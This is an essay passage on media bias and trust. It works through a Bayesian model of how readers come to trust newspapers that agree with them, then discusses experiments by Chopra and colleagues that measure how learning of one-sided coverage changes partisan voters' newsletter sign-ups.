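Newspaper slant that follows readers' politics is evidence against propaganda, but it doesn't show that readers want justifications. Readers who care only about accuracy can also end up with a newspaper that agrees with them, because they trust it. Gentzkow and Shapiro built a model on this idea.

Suppose a reader thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be good, with stories that are right 90% of the time, or worthless, with stories that are right half the time. She is 80% sure of something, and the paper reports it. A good paper would agree with her 74% of the time and a worthless one 50%, so she should now be 60% sure that the paper is good. If it agrees with her on five separate questions like this, she should be 88% sure. If a rival paper disagrees with her on all five, she should think it only 4% likely to be good.

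Her calculation would be the same even if all five of her opinions were wrong. But if she found out that one of the first paper's five stories was false, her confidence in that paper should fall from 88% to about 49%, a correction that a reader who can't check the stories never gets to make.

Dislike may also affect trust. According to a paper from the Berlin School of Economics, a 2023 study by Burdea and others found that coldness towards the other party was the most important predictor of partisan bias in judging the credibility of sources. That suggests the bias comes from more than ignorance of the other side. But people may use their dislike as a rough guide to who is honest, without wanting any particular story to be true.

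Chopra and colleagues separated trust from the wish for agreement by showing people what a newspaper had left out. They told Biden and Trump voters that the Congressional Budget Office expected a $15 minimum wage to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. *The Boston Herald* had run one article that gave only the jobs figure and another that gave both, and the researchers told each person about one of the two. A second experiment used a Republican health plan that would reduce the deficit but leave over 20 million more people uninsured, and the one-sided article gave only the number of uninsured. Respondents could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of the *Herald*'s articles on economic policy.

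Some voters turned out to be put off by an opposing slant. Between 18 and 19% of them signed up when the *Herald* had given both figures. The table shows, in percentage points, how learning of a one-sided article changed sign-ups.

| What the *Herald* left out | Trump voters | Biden voters |
|---|---|---|
| The figure that suited Democrats | +0.5 | −8.6 |
| The figure that suited Republicans | −5.2 | −2.6 |

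Only the drops of 8.6 and 5.2 points are too large to attribute to chance. Voters were less willing to take a newsletter slanted against their own side but largely accepted one slanted in its favour. Both groups of voters rated the slanted newsletter as less accurate whichever way it leaned, so they can't simply have mistaken it for an accurate one. But if they had wanted only agreement, a slant in their favour should have attracted more of them, and it didn't. Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy and agreement mattered about equally.

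A voter who cares mainly about jobs could have an honest reason to accept a friendly slant, because she may want an editor who picks out stories about jobs. Few respondents gave reasons like this when asked to explain their choice in their own words, although people can't always identify their own motives. About 54% of those who saw a one-sided report attributed the omission to political bias, compared with 12% of those who saw a full one.

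This is also a slight problem for Williams, who thinks a justification is useful only if its source seems objective. These voters noticed the bias, and many signed up anyway. Perhaps a source can be openly partisan as long as each fact it prints is true. The newsletter was also free, so respondents gave up little by signing up, although in a separate experiment people who signed up were willing to pay more for a newspaper subscription.

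A stricter test would offer people a prize for answering a factual question correctly and let them consult one newspaper first. If a man reads his own side's paper for pleasure but turns to a neutral one for the prize, he knows the neutral paper is more reliable and has been reading his own side's because it agrees with him. If he consults his own side's paper both times, he probably trusts it, and feedback on its mistakes might change his mind, as it did for participants in *Facts Over Partisanship*. But a man who has convinced himself that his side's paper is the most reliable would also consult it for the prize, so the test can miss people who have deceived themselves about whom to trust.
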